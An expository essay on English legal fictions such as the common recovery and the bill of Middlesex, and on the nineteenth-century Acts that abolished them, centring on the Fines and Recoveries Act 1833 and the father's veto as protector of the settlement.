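# How legal fictions end: statutes that abolish old forms after the substance has moved

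## Legal fictions and the statutes that ended them

A legal fiction is a false statement that a court knowingly relies on and will not let anyone disprove. English common law relied on many of them. As late as 1830, a creditor could begin a suit over an unpaid bill by falsely claiming that he owed the Crown money, and a landowner could sell family land that the law forbade him to sell by arranging a lawsuit against himself and deliberately losing it. Lawyers, judges and members of Parliament all knew that these were fictions. Parliament abolished most of them between 1819 and 1875, often long after the changes they had made possible had become routine.

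A statute that abolishes an old legal form after practice has changed may only update the law's wording to match that practice, or it may also transfer power or money from one person to another. The Act's title is not enough to tell which. The same question would arise wherever legal form and actual practice differed, and it could arise in the future if AI systems come to make the real decisions about assets that humans legally own.

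### What counts as a fiction

Daniel Klerman's *Legal Fictions as Strategic Instruments* (2009) defines a legal fiction as a false statement of fact that judges do not let the opposing party contest. Lawyers called such an allegation "non-traversable" because a formal denial in the old courts was a "traverse".

Klerman's example is a lawsuit from 1442, in which a creditor sued in the Court of Common Pleas over a debt that had arisen in Paris. Lawyers generally understood that Common Pleas could not hear claims on debts from overseas, so the creditor alleged that Paris was in the kingdom of England. The debtor replied that it was in the kingdom of France. The court's chief judge argued against the debtor, who was unwilling to stake his defence on the location of Paris and asked for more time.

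The debtor had no good way to challenge the fiction that Paris was in England. If he had argued that the claim was bad in law, the court would have assumed for that argument that the creditor's facts were true, including the location of Paris. If he had asked for a jury to decide where Paris was, Klerman thinks the judges would probably have refused or told the jurors to decide only whether he had repaid the debt. This is uncertain because the debtor never pressed the point. An appeal would have gone to the Court of King's Bench, which had to accept the facts in the official record, and according to the record the debt arose in England. But the fiction only got the case into a convenient court, and the debtor could still prove that he had paid.

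A fiction in this sense differs from a modern presumption that nobody may rebut, such as the rule that a husband is the father of his wife's child. A child relying on that rule only has to allege the marriage, which is true, and the husband usually is the father. The old English fictions required a party to allege facts that were almost always false.

Shmilovits's *Legal Fictions in Private Law* defines a fiction more broadly, as a false assumption that a court knowingly relies on. This definition applies even when nobody pleads anything untrue. One example is the maxim that everybody knows the law. In May 1799 Parliament extended the offence of malicious shooting to the high seas. In June Richard Bailey committed it aboard a ship that news of the Act could not practically have reached. The court nevertheless held that he knew the law and convicted him of a capital crime. George III later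 pardoned him on the advice of the judges who had tried him.

The opening definition combines two elements. From Shmilovits it takes the requirement that the court knows the statement is false, which separates a fiction from a mistake. Klerman adds that the other side may not disprove the statement, as it could an ordinary lie.

### Staged lawsuits and bare titles

Shmilovits lists the common recovery among eleven old legal fictions, but Klerman leaves it out. The common recovery was a lawsuit that turned entailed land, which had to descend to the grantee's heirs of the body, into land its holder could sell. The parties made false allegations, but the judges only had to ignore the falsehoods. They never had to stop anyone from denying the allegations, because everyone in the case had agreed beforehand to make it succeed.

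Klerman's line is more useful for studying abolition. In a staged lawsuit, which lawyers call "collusive", both sides have agreed on the outcome to get a legal effect. The common recovery was one example. Another was the fine, a suit that ended in a recorded compromise and was used to transfer land or bar claims to it.

Klerman suspects that many fictions began as staged lawsuits. The first creditors to plead that Paris was in England may have faced debtors who also preferred an English court, and judges had no reason to object when neither party did. Then some debtor may have changed his mind partway through the case, and the judges held him to the story. After that, they could easily have imposed it on debtors who had never agreed to it. This is conjecture for the Paris pleadings, but the record clearly shows that some other fictions began as staged lawsuits.

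A bare title is ownership in name only, with no remaining power to use the property, make decisions about it or profit from it. It differs from a legal fiction because the documents truthfully name the holder as owner and no sham proceeding is involved.

These differences determined how each could end. Parliament could abolish a fiction by telling lawyers to leave it out. Section 49 of the *Common Law Procedure Act 1852* lists customary false statements, including the "losing and finding" of goods that had not been lost and the "Force and Arms" alleged in trespasses committed without force or weapons. It orders pleaders to omit these statements, and lawsuits then went ahead without them. A year later, in the *Common Law Procedure Amendment Act (Ireland) 1853*, Parliament banned any "useless Form or Fiction".

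Parliament could not simply abolish a staged lawsuit, because people used it to get something they wanted. It also had to give them another way to get it. The long title of the *Fines and Recoveries Act 1833* mentions both the abolition of fines and recoveries and "the substitution of more simple modes of assurance", assurance being the lawyers' word for a transfer of land. A bare title raises a further difficulty because someone holds it. Ending one means taking something from a particular person, even if only a name on a document, and deciding who gets it.

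Here, the form of an arrangement is what is happening according to the law's words, documents and titles, and the substance is who actually decides and who actually benefits.

### Writs, forms of action and the three courts

The need for fictions came from the way a lawsuit began. A plaintiff in the king's courts first had to buy an original writ, a sealed strip of parchment about eleven inches long, written in Latin. The Chancery, the king's writing office, issued it in the king's name, normally to the sheriff of the county. In a specimen writ of debt from 1318, which Shmilovits reproduces, the king orders the sheriff to command B to pay A twenty pounds or else come to Westminster and explain why not. The plaintiff supplied the names, the place and the sum. The rest of the wording was fixed, and the operative words barely changed in six centuries of use.

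Every common-law claim had to fit one of the forms of action, which were fixed types of lawsuit, each begun by its own writ and with its own wording and procedure. The legal historian F. W. Maitland (1909) explains in *The Forms of Action at Common Law* that the choice of form determined whether the plaintiff could force the defendant to appear by summons or by arrest, the words of the defence, the means of enforcing judgment and the mode of trial. Trial was usually by jury but might in theory be by battle, or by "wager of law", in which the defendant swore to his own innocence and eleven others swore to his honesty. In the last years of wager of law, the eleven were strangers whom the court porters hired out for a fee. In some of the oldest forms, a party could suspend the action for a year and a day by taking to his bed.

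The choice of form was also final. A plaintiff who picked the wrong one lost, however good the claim. Nor could a plaintiff safely rely on a rule from one form in another, because each had built up its own precedents. If the facts fitted no form, the plaintiff had no remedy.

For a time in the thirteenth century, new writs solved this problem. According to the treatise known as Bracton, from the reign of Henry III, there may be as many forms of action as there are causes for complaint. Then Parliament came to resent anything that looked like legislation without its consent, and the Chancery became cautious. After that, a new grievance had to fit an existing form. Lawyers managed this by describing new grievances in old words, and so got what Maitland called "modern results out of medieval premises". Lobban (2015) makes the general point in *Legal fictions before the age of reform* that courts,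 by accepting false statements of fact, let the law develop while disguising the change.

Another group of fictions arose from the division of work among the three common-law courts at Westminster. Each court had four judges and, originally, its own business. Common Pleas heard ordinary disputes over land and contract, King's Bench dealt with matters that touched the king, including breaches of his peace, and the Exchequer handled the royal revenue. Land and debt cases were lucrative, and judges and clerks kept the fees they collected. Because plaintiffs chose the court, King's Bench and the Exchequer had a strong incentive to find ways to hear these cases. Klerman describes how they used fictions to do so.

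King's Bench had always been able to hear any claim against a person already in its custody. From the fifteenth century, a plaintiff claiming a debt could therefore begin with a "bill of Middlesex", which alleged an invented trespass in that county. The court recorded a fictitious arrest and release on bail. It treated a defendant on bail as being in custody, so it could then hear the debt claim. When the defendant appeared, the judges refused to hear any argument about the trespass or the arrest. The bill also saved the plaintiff the price of a Chancery writ.

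In the Exchequer, the plaintiff claimed that he owed money to the king and that the defendant's failure to pay him left him so much the less (in Latin *quo minus*) able to pay that debt. This turned a private dispute into a matter of royal revenue. Common Pleas had needed no fiction to get its cases, but by now it was losing them to cheaper courts and adopted one to compete. Eventually, nearly every case in all three courts opened with a false statement about why the court could hear it.

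### The abolishing Acts

Parliament dismantled the old forms of procedure over more than half a century. It began in 1819 with *An Act to abolish Appeals of Murder, Treason, Felony or other Offences*, which removed obsolete procedure but no legal fiction. The later Acts dealt with more central parts of the law. Those of 1832 and 1852 concerned "personal" actions, meaning claims for debts, goods or damages. The Real Property Limitation Act of 1833 concerned "real" and "mixed" actions, in which the plaintiff claimed land. The last group, the Judicature Acts, extended the reforms to equity, the separate body of rules that the Court of Chancery had administered alongside the common law.

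| Date | Act | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1819 | *An Act to abolish Appeals of Murder, Treason, Felony or other Offences* | "Appeals", meaning private accusations of murder and other crimes, and trial by battle in land cases |
| 1832 | Uniformity of Process Act | The separate original writs for personal actions |
| 1833 | Real Property Limitation Act | Sixty named actions for land, and nearly all others of the kind |
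| 1833 | *Fines and Recoveries Act 1833* | Fines and common recoveries, from the end of that year |
| 1852 | *Common Law Procedure Act 1852* | The need to name a form of action in the writ, and false statements in pleadings, including the invented lease in ejectment (the action for recovering land) |
| 1873–75 | Judicature Acts | The last distinct forms of action, and the separate administration of law and equity |

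Maitland counted about 72 forms of action in 1830 and about 12 in 1874. A single section of the Real Property Limitation Act abolished sixty of them. Few litigants can have noticed, because ejectment had long since replaced nearly all of those sixty in practice. Parliament kept ejectment and three actions that ejectment could not replace: two by which a widow claimed her share of her husband's land, and one for disputes over the right to appoint a parish clergyman. It replaced those three with modern actions in 1860.

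Scholars date the end of the forms of action to either 1852 or 1875. Shmilovits chooses 1852, when plaintiffs no longer had to name a form in the writ. Maitland thought that blow "was not heavy enough", because lawyers went on treating debt, trespass and the other forms as distinct until the Judicature Act of 1873 and its rules took effect in 1875. Both dates are right, since Shmilovits is dating the end of the requirement to name a form and Maitland the end of the forms as categories in procedure.

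### Four questions for each Act

A ratifying statute is an Act that changes the form to match the substance and leaves who decides and who benefits as they were. Lateness alone does not make an Act one of these, because Parliament can tidy up an old practice and slip in a real change on the same page. Four questions separate the cases:

1. Who held the substance before the Act?
2. What did the Act remove?
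3. What did it carry over?
4. What was new?

An Act ratifies only if the answer to the fourth question is "little". New paperwork does not count as new here if it has the same effect on the same people as the old paperwork. A power, benefit or burden that someone did not have before does count, and so does the loss of one.

The test gives different results for two sections of the Act of 1819. The second section abolished trial by battle in the writ of right, the oldest action for land. It ratified existing practice and changed almost nothing. Juries had largely replaced battle by about 1300, so the defendant lost an option that had been a dead letter for centuries. The writ of right itself continued, even in suits already before the courts.

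The first section abolished appeals of murder and other crimes. Private accusers had been able to bring their own criminal proceedings through these appeals, and Parliament's complaint that they had proved "oppressive" suggests that the power still had some effect. The section preserved no part of that power. It removed an option for accusers and a risk for the accused, so on this point the Act changed the substance along with the form.

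## Why known fictions lasted, and what made Parliament act

Trial by battle had been obsolete for about five centuries when Parliament abolished it for land cases in 1819, and the delay had harmed hardly anyone. The common recovery's survival is harder to explain, because landowners used it all the time. *The origin and development of the common recovery* (Biancalana, 2009) counts a handful of recoveries in most years of the 1440s, about a dozen a year in the 1450s and 240 in 1502. By then it was an established way of conveying land, and it remained one until 1833. Lawyers and members of Parliament knew that a recovery was a sham lawsuit, so ignorance cannot explain the delay in abolishing it.

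### Three explanations of the fictions

The philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham blamed the judges. He defined a fiction of law as a "willful falsehood, having for its object the stealing of legislative power", a definition Klerman quotes. Bentham thought judges used fictions to take power from Parliament because they wanted fees.

Klerman replies that Parliament knew what was happening and could have stopped it. Many of its members were lawyers. Judges discussed fictions in open court, and William Blackstone, the best-known legal writer of the eighteenth century, commented on them in print. Parliament occasionally legislated against a particular fiction, but it left the most important ones alone.

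Klerman's own evidence supports Bentham more than this reply suggests, because it includes cases in which judges defied Parliament. A statute of the late thirteenth century let a party write down an argument or ruling that the court had left out of its official record, and required the judge to seal the document if it was accurate. With one of these "bills of exceptions", the debtor in the Paris case could have shown an appeal court that the judges would not let a jury consider where Paris was. But judges routinely refused to seal them. The Chancery rebuked some of the judges, and one was ordered to explain himself to the king, without lasting effect. Parliament later tried to restrict the bill of Middlesex too, and King's Bench adjusted the procedure to escape the restriction. Still, Bentham's theory does not explain why Parliament let centuries pass without trying again with a stronger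 Act.

Not everyone who agreed that judges had made law in this way thought it was theft. Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, reports a speech of October 1831 by the Irish leader and barrister Daniel O'Connell. He said approvingly that the judges who introduced fines and recoveries were more enlightened than the legislature and had "usurped the power of an Act of Parliament".

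The legal historian Henry Maine offered a different explanation in *Ancient Law* (1861). He thought that law catches up with society through fictions, then equity, then legislation, always in that order. Fictions come first because a young society wants improvement but also has a "superstitious disrelish for change". A fiction satisfies both feelings because it changes the law but keeps its words the same.

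Klerman points out that the English dates run in almost exactly the opposite order. Parliament had passed a substantial body of legislation by about 1300. The Chancery was regularly giving equitable remedies by the late fourteenth century. The most important fictions came later still, between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries, in a legal system already several hundred years old. English lawyers also had no general dislike of change. With a few exceptions, they admitted that their law had improved over time and were proud of it.

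Klerman's own explanation combines the judges' fees with the narrowness of appeals. Fees gave judges a reason to attract plaintiffs from other courts, but if King's Bench had openly announced that it would now hear ordinary debt cases, an appeal court could have reversed the decision as bad in law. A fiction removed that risk because, as in the Paris case, appeal judges could look only at the official record, which the clerks of the court under appeal wrote. The clerks included the plaintiff's allegations, which satisfied the old rules, and left out the defendant's attempt to deny them, so the record showed no error to correct.

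This protection mattered because the appeal judges were often competitors. King's Bench heard appeals from Common Pleas. From 1585, the judges of Common Pleas and the Exchequer heard appeals from King's Bench, in a court called the Exchequer Chamber. King's Bench then used the fictions in ejectment to draw land cases away from Common Pleas, even though Common Pleas judges would review its decisions. Those judges could have tried to widen the scope of appeals, but King's Bench could then have looked more closely at Common Pleas decisions too, and the Common Pleas judges spent most of their time and earned most of their fees in their own court.

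Two comparisons support Klerman. In France and other countries with a similar procedure, appeal judges could re-examine the facts and call witnesses, and fictions never became as common or as blatant as in England. The other comparison is with the English Court of Admiralty, which could hear disputes over contracts made at sea. To get more business, it let plaintiffs claim that contracts made in England had been made on the high seas. Admiralty's findings of fact did not have the protected status of a common-law record, so King's Bench eventually allowed defendants to prove where the contract was made.

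The timing fits Klerman's theory less well. Before 1585, appeals from King's Bench went to the House of Lords, whose records include only five cases between 1514 and 1589. King's Bench had little to fear from a court that heard so few appeals and had no fees of its own at stake. Klerman admits he cannot satisfactorily explain why it would have expected the Lords to reverse it. His theory also predicts more new fictions after 1585, when rival judges took over the appeals, but King's Bench probably invented them more slowly than before. He suggests this was because it had already taken most of the business it could get.

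Even if Klerman is right about why judges adopted fictions, we still need to explain why the fictions survived into the nineteenth century. Part of his answer is that few people had a strong reason to object, because competition between the courts made lawsuits cheaper and quicker. His theory does not apply to staged lawsuits such as fines and recoveries, because neither side wanted to appeal. Explaining why these lasted until 1833 requires looking at who would have lost from their abolition.

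### Offices held as property

Many court officers owned their jobs and lived on the fees. In March 1824 Lord Althorp, a Whig member of the Commons, was promoting a bill to move small debt claims from the Westminster courts to county courts. The Attorney General asked the House to compensate the officers who would lose business, and his speech in Hansard describes what they stood to lose. A statute from the reign of Henry VI allowed the chief justices of King's Bench and Common Pleas to sell certain offices, and Parliament had confirmed the practice in 1809. In law the buyer had a freehold in the office, as a landowner had in land. The chief clerk of King's Bench made about £7,000 a year. When that post fell vacant, Chief Justice Lord Ellenborough turned down £80,000 for it and gave it to his son, who inherited little else. The three prothonotaries, or chief clerks, of Common Pleas had generally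 paid about £10,000 for their places.

This trade in offices also gave the chief justices an interest in keeping up their courts' business. Klerman's account of judges living partly on fees concerns the period before 1800, but in 1824 a chief justice could still sell an office, and its price depended on the fees it brought in. James Abercromby, who opposed compensation, said in the debate that if the officers' incomes fell, the chief justice would get proportionately less for the offices when they next became his to sell.

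The Solicitor General compared the case to fines and recoveries, and asked whether the officers who dealt with those would not be entitled to compensation if Parliament abolished them. Althorp thought nobody was responsible for such indirect losses. He said that when Parliament authorised a shorter road between two towns, it paid nothing to the innkeeper on the old one. Another member replied that the owner of a ferry did get compensation when someone built a bridge. Abercromby said that many people had paid for an expensive legal education on the assumption that King's Bench would keep its business. The House would have laughed at them if they had asked for money, he said, and he saw no difference between their claim and the officers'.

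The House, sitting as a committee, rejected Althorp's amendment and approved lifetime compensation for the existing officers, at an estimated cost of £5,000 to £6,000 a year. This was a small sum for the Treasury, but such claims could still discourage reform. Althorp said he would have been very reluctant to propose the bill if he had foreseen the demand for compensation.

Parliament was willing to protect these incomes even when it abolished the procedure that produced them. One of the Attorney General's precedents came from the reign of William III, when Parliament abolished an oppressive writ but ordered that the officer's fees continue as if the court had issued it.

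Officers like these benefited from the form itself. Abolishing a useless proceeding might leave landowners with the same powers as before, but the clerk who recorded it lost income. For him, the Act changed the substance unless someone compensated him.

### Fear for titles and attachment to the old law

Landowners had a different reason for caution, because their titles often depended on fines and recoveries from earlier generations, and a careless reform might throw those titles into doubt. Hansard reports that in a March 1827 debate on a modest land law bill, one member warned that it involved the "vital principles of every species of landed property". The Attorney General was willing to simplify the forms but wanted the greatest caution.

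Stephen Lushington, who favoured reform, gave examples in the same debate of how complicated titles had become. One summary of a title ran to 800 sheets. In another case, he was involved in buying land sold under an Act of Parliament. The conveyancer, a lawyer who specialised in transferring land, objected that the title was doubtful, even though he had drafted the Act himself. Removing the doubt cost a hundred guineas. Lushington told the story to show that the law needed changing, but it also gave landowners a reason to worry about new statutes.

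The old forms also endangered titles to land, which gave landowners worried about their titles a reason to want fines and recoveries abolished. According to Hansard, a member told the Commons in December 1831 about a Chancery case in the news that week. Someone had made a mistake in a fine in 1723, and more than a century later the court allowed a claimant to recover the land because of it, although the land had changed hands several times and was mortgaged. O'Connell, who had praised the judges for inventing the system, now supported its abolition. Hansard records that he argued in June 1832 that the useless forms cost money and endangered titles.

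Lawyers' attachment to the old system is hard to measure, because much of the evidence comes from people complaining about that attachment. In the 1827 debate Ralph Bernal said that some lawyers lived on the abuses of the system and would do all they could to keep them. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, replied that he expected no such resistance and that some of the most eminent men in the profession had offered to help. In the best-known remark, from a June 1828 speech in Hansard, the barrister and reformer Henry Brougham told the Commons that a "learned person" had reportedly said he would rather have his bowels torn out than see fines and recoveries abolished. Brougham gave no name and was repeating hearsay, so the story is better evidence of what reformers thought of their opponents than of what any lawyer said.

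John Campbell, the barrister who led the official inquiry into land law, described the same attitude more soberly in December 1830. In Hansard's *General Register for Deeds*, he says that some eminent people thought land law almost perfect and were bound to think any change mischievous. Campbell complained that the law kept old rules after the reasons for them had gone. Maine's "disrelish for change" fits Campbell's opponents better than the judges who invented the fictions. But few of those opponents were willing to defend fines and recoveries in public. When Campbell introduced his bill to abolish them in October 1831, the Tory lawyer Sir Charles Wetherell objected to his calling them a remnant of "feudal barbarism", but agreed, in Hansard's report, that the system needed some improvement.

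### Humphreys and the commissions of 1828

Parliament needed to know what the officers did and earned before it could decide what to do about them. In 1815 the Crown appointed a royal commission to investigate. British History Online's *List of commissions and officials* (1984) lists eight reports from the commission by 1824, covering the Chancery, the three common-law courts, and the church and Admiralty courts.

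The pressure to reform land law itself owed much to *Observations on the Actual State of the English Laws of Real Property*, which the conveyancer James Humphreys published in 1826. The book included the outline of a code to replace the existing law. One member of the Commons praised it for being understandable without technical knowledge. Edward Sugden, another leading conveyancer, published a reply the same year. Campbell later credited Humphreys with first drawing public attention to the law's defects.

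Peel said in 1827 that he would prefer a commission to a hurried bill. In 1828 the Commons adopted a motion by Brougham calling for inquiries, and the government set up two commissions. The one on procedure in the common-law courts began in May, and the one on real property (land) began in June. Each had five members, with salaries of £1,200.

Humphreys was not appointed to the commission. In the June 1828 Commons debate recorded in Hansard, Peel explained that Humphreys had started a controversy, so appointing him would have meant appointing his opponents as well. Peel wanted a small commission of people who had not committed themselves, made up of one common lawyer, two conveyancers and two lawyers from the equity courts. They were free to ask Humphreys for evidence. Sir Francis Burdett compared the commission without Humphreys to a performance of *Hamlet* without Hamlet. Joseph Hume complained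 that the government preferred men whose minds were "a blank sheet of paper". Humphreys did advise the commissioners informally, and Campbell paid tribute to him in the Commons after his death.

In their first report, delivered in May 1829, the real property commissioners found that the substance of the law, meaning the rights that people could hold in land, was close to perfect, and that the serious defects lay in the means of creating and transferring those rights. The commissioners were successful practitioners, and Humphreys would hardly have agreed with them. But their view made abolition much easier to accept. If a fine or recovery was only a bad means of transfer, Parliament could provide a better one without reopening the question of who should have the power to sell family land.

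The commissioners produced three more reports by April 1833. According to Hansard, Brougham, by then Lord Chancellor, told the Lords that the commissioners had refused any pay for the last year. Sokol's *Jeremy Bentham and the Real Property Commission of 1828* (1992) describes the legislation that followed as important but piecemeal, with no attempt at a major revision. The common-law commissioners reported on process, practice and pleading in 1829, 1830 and 1831. Four of the original five became judges, so some of them soon had to work with the results of their proposals.

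Open opposition explains little of the last delay, the four years between the first report on land and the abolition of fines and recoveries. According to Hansard, the Lord Chancellor told the Lords in April 1830 that the commissioners' proposals were closely connected and that it would be hazardous to legislate on one before seeing the whole. After that, the main difficulty was getting Parliament's attention. When Campbell presented another of the commission's proposals, a national register of deeds, in December 1830, he spoke to nearly empty benches because the other members had gone to dinner. He introduced the bill on fines and recoveries in October 1831 with no hope of passing it that session. By June 1832 others had postponed it so often that he refused to wait any longer, although the Solicitor General, who said he did not oppose the bill, asked him for another delay.

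### Salaries and compensation

During these years Parliament also began to replace fees with salaries. In August 1833 the Solicitor General presented a bill to reform the offices of the Court of Chancery, and his figures are in Hansard. Thirteen of the offices were close to sinecures, since the holders were paid but appointed deputies to do the work. Past Lord Chancellors had given these posts to relatives, and families had included them in marriage settlements. The holders received £18,268 a year, and deputies and expenses took another £6,202. The reformed offices would cost £2,800. Two of the old offices, both held by the Lord Chancellor's brother, would be abolished at once, but the others would end only as they fell vacant.

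The bill would also put the ten Masters, senior officials of the court, on a fixed salary of £2,500 a year. They had been receiving an average of £3,900 a year from fees and other payments. Their chief clerks made about £1,300 each in gratuities, which appeared in bills of costs that the clerks were responsible for checking. The Solicitor General thought this arrangement very open to abuse.

The bill left compensation to the Treasury, and one member explained that some claims would be awkward because clerks in the court's Report Office paid £1,000 to join and then moved up as higher posts fell vacant. A junior clerk had therefore paid for income he had not yet begun to receive. Nearly twenty years later, UK Parliament's *Court of Chancery Act 1852* put all the court's officers on salaries and, from 28 October of that year, barred them from taking fees for their own use.

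If Klerman is right that fees drove the growth of fictions, replacing fees with salaries removed the motive. But that change did not have to come first, since Parliament abolished fines and recoveries in 1833, when the Chancery was only beginning to change to salaries. Parliament did need an answer to the officers' claim for compensation, which the Solicitor General had foreseen in 1824.

Peel had provided most of that answer before Campbell introduced his bill. In January 1832 Campbell asked the Commons to agree in principle to compensate officers who would lose by the bill. Peel replied, in Hansard's account, that this was unnecessary. He was tired of settling such claims one at a time and had introduced a general measure in July 1830. Another member read out the part that covered "persons holding offices connected with the passing of fines and recoveries". Campbell thought the measure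 left out some of these officers, but he withdrew his proposal.

Lord Milton said in the same debate that the bill would benefit the landed interest, and he thought it wrong to tax people who owned no land to help those who did. If the officers were to be compensated, those who gained should pay. Parliament abolished fines and recoveries the next year and dealt with the offices attached to them in a separate Act of 1835.

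## Replacing a staged lawsuit with a deed: the Fines and Recoveries Act 1833

Campbell's bill had its third reading in the Lords on 19 August 1833, as Hansard records, and became law nine days later. From the following January, a family that wanted to sell entailed land no longer had to stage a lawsuit and could instead sign and register a deed. Whether the Act changed more than the procedure depends on what the lawsuit had done for each member of the family, particularly the father, to whom it gave a power that no rule of law openly stated.

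### What the steps of a recovery achieved

A statute of 1285 known as *De Donis* gave entails their force. Before it, as Topham explains in *Real Property, An Introductory Explanation Of The Law Relating To Land*, the courts read a grant to "A and the heirs of his body" as letting A sell the land outright once he had a child. The grantor had hardly intended that, and the statute took the power away. Lawyers eventually restored it by inventing the common recovery, which Hopkins, in *Handbook On The Law Of Real Property*, dates to about 200 years after the statute, though Biancalana's count of recoveries in the 1440s suggests that it came somewhat sooner.

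The recovery relied on a warranty, a guarantee of title. In medieval law, anyone who guaranteed another person's title had to hand over land of equal value if the title failed. If a court ordered a guarantor to replace the land, it could therefore take entailed land from a family without, in theory, making the heirs poorer. The guarantor used in a recovery owned no land, so in practice the heirs received nothing.

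The University of Nottingham's *Common Recovery*, a guide for readers of old deeds, transcribes a recovery from 1817. Sir Thomas Woollaston White held entailed land at East Markham and Tuxford in Nottinghamshire. On 8 April he conveyed it to James Hall, who was to act as the defendant. Thomas Ward Denison then sued Hall in the Court of Common Pleas, alleging that one Hugh Hunt had wrongfully evicted him from the land within the last thirty years. Hall answered that White had guaranteed his title, and called on White to defend it. White in turn called on George Humphrys, who was waiting in court. Humphrys denied that Hunt had evicted anybody and offered to let a jury decide. Denison asked for permission to speak to Humphrys in private, and the two left the courtroom together, but Humphrys did not return with him.

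The court found Humphrys in contempt and gave Denison the land. It ordered White to compensate Hall with land of equal value, and Humphrys to compensate White. The last guarantor was often the court crier, and nobody expected him to provide the land. The imaginary evictor was usually called "Hugh Hunt". The sheriff reported that he had put Denison in possession on 22 May, about six weeks after the opening deed. That deed had already settled that the land would go from Denison to two trustees for sale, and the Duke of Newcastle eventually bought it.

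Each of these steps had a legal purpose. The action could be brought only against someone with a "freehold", an interest in the land lasting at least a lifetime, so the opening deed gave the defendant one. White was made a guarantor because a judgment against him as defendant would have bound only the interest he held at the time. As a guarantor he lost every claim he might have to the land, including any that nobody had noticed. Humphrys's guarantee barred the heirs' claims, since any land he handed over would in theory have descended to them under the same entail. Because he disappeared, the court did not have to hold a trial.

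Judges protected the procedure. According to Williams, in *Principles Of The Law Of Real Property*, they regarded the right to "suffer" a recovery, as lawyers put it, as inseparable from an entail, and held that every attempt to restrain it was void. The Spectator's *Legal Fictions* (1888) retells an old law report about a barrister named Hoord who attacked recoveries in court. The Chief Justice, Sir James Dyer, told him that anyone who spoke against them was unworthy of the profession. Williams called the proceeding "solemn juggling" and thought it had lasted because it benefited the community.

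A fine, a recorded compromise in which one party acknowledged that the land belonged to the other, did less to an entail than a recovery. Williams explains that a fine by the holder of an entail cut off his own descendants but not anyone due to take the land after his line died out. Fines could also limit outsiders' claims to land, whether or not it was entailed. If the court proclaimed the fine several times, outsiders generally had five years to assert a claim before they lost it.

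### One family's sale in 1830 and in 1834

Suppose a landowner has left a farm to a father for life, then to his son and the heirs of the son's body, and then, if the son's line dies out, to a cousin. In 1830 the father lives on the farm and collects the rents. The son, who is twenty-three and unmarried, holds the entail but will get the farm only when his father dies. They agree to sell the farm to a neighbour.

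The son cannot arrange a recovery alone, because the defendant must have a freehold in present possession and the father holds it. The father therefore conveys his interest to a cooperative lawyer. The neighbour sues the lawyer, the lawyer calls on the son, the son calls on the crier, and the crier walks out. The neighbour now owns the farm outright, and neither the son's future children nor the cousin can claim it. This has to happen during the law terms, since it is formally a court case. Williams says the papers passed through so many hands that mistakes were common and the expense was always great.

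If the father refuses, there can be no recovery during his lifetime, but the son can still levy a fine. The neighbour then gets the farm when the father dies and keeps it for as long as the son has living descendants, after which it goes to the cousin. A buyer would pay much less for that.

The father could therefore stop a full sale, though no judge or statute had expressly given fathers a veto. His power was a by-product of the rule about whom a claimant could sue.

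Section 2 of the *Fines and Recoveries Act 1833* voids any fine or recovery after 31 December 1833 unless the parties had already taken out a writ. Section 15 gives the holder of an entail "full Power to dispose" of any interest in the land, up to outright ownership, whether he already possesses it or is still waiting for it. His deed binds his descendants and everyone due to take the land after them, including the King. It does not affect interests that come before the entail, so the father keeps his right to the farm for life unless he sells it too.

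The father now signs as "protector of the settlement", the settlement being the will or deed that created the entail. The family's needs have hardly changed, and nearly everything the lawsuit did for them has an equivalent:

| What the family needed | Sale in 1830 | Sale in 1834 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to sell outright | A judgment in a suit that the family arranged to lose | The son's power to dispose of the land (s. 15) |
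| The father's agreement | He conveys his interest to the nominal defendant | He consents as protector (s. 34) |
| An end to the claims of descendants and the cousin | The crier's promise of other land | The Act's statement that the deed binds them (s. 15) |
| An official record | The rolls of Common Pleas | Enrolment of the deed in Chancery (s. 41) |
| A lesser sale if the father refuses | A fine | A deed without his consent (s. 34) |

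The son could use any deed that would have served an outright owner, but he could not break the entail by will or by a mere contract to sell (s. 40). He had to enrol the deed within six months or it had no effect under the Act, and section 47 barred the courts of equity from helping him. Leases of up to twenty-one years at or near a full rent needed no enrolment. According to Hansard, Campbell had promised the Commons in April 1831 that people would be able to do in a few hours what had taken a considerable time by fine or recovery.

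Some families had already contracted to levy a fine or suffer a recovery but had not yet done so. Section 3 required them to make the equivalent deed instead. Where the new kind of deed could not achieve what they had agreed, they signed one declaring that it would have the same effect as the fine or recovery, so the old law still determined what these few deeds did.

### The father as protector

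The title of protector was new, but in an ordinary family settlement the protector was the father himself, because section 22 gave the position to the owner of the first interest that came before the entail under the same settlement. Topham instead describes the protector as a new officer whom the Act created to take the father's place.

Parliament left the protector as free to refuse consent as a father had been before the Act, when he could decline to help his son with a recovery for any reason or none. Section 36 gave the protector "absolute Discretion", declared that he was not a trustee of his power, and forbade courts of equity to interfere with it. Any arrangement to control his decision, or promise by him to withhold consent, was void. He could not revoke his consent once he had given it (s. 44). If the son went bankrupt, the official who sold his entailed land could sell no more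 than the son could have sold, and the official also needed the protector's consent for an outright sale.

Sections 29 to 31 are the best evidence that the draftsman was copying an existing power. They cover cases where the ordinary rule would have given the veto to someone who had not held it under the old law. Each section instead gives the veto to whoever would have been the "proper Person" to have provided the nominal defendant in a recovery, so lawyers still had to work out who that would have been under the abolished procedure.

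Section 29 covers interests that had changed hands by the end of 1833. If the father had sold his life interest to a moneylender in 1825, for example, the moneylender became the protector, because he held the freehold and a recovery had needed his cooperation. Section 30 covers a father who had also owned the right to the land after the son's line died out, and had sold that right. As protector, he could have joined his son in destroying the right he had sold, so the Act barred him from that role if the old law would not have given him a part in the recovery.

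In some settlements a trustee held the legal title for the father's lifetime while the father took all the rents. A recovery had needed the trustee's signature, although he had no interest of his own in the land. For settlements made before the Act, section 31 made him protector, with the same veto as before. For later settlements, section 27 excluded a "bare Trustee" from the position. Parliament thus removed the trustee's veto only where nobody had yet arranged their affairs around it.

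### The base fee and family bargains

If the father refused consent, the son could still sign and enrol a deed. This deed gave the buyer a "base fee", ownership that lasts only as long as the seller's line of descendants. When the line died out, the land went to the cousin. Topham points out that a deed without consent had the same effect as a fine.

After the father died, there was usually no protector, and the son could sign a further deed turning the buyer's base fee into full ownership (s. 19). If the son had also died, the power passed to whichever descendant would by then have held the entail, and the buyer needed his agreement. While there was still a protector, the further deed also required his consent (s. 35), so the son could not avoid needing his father's consent by splitting the sale in two.

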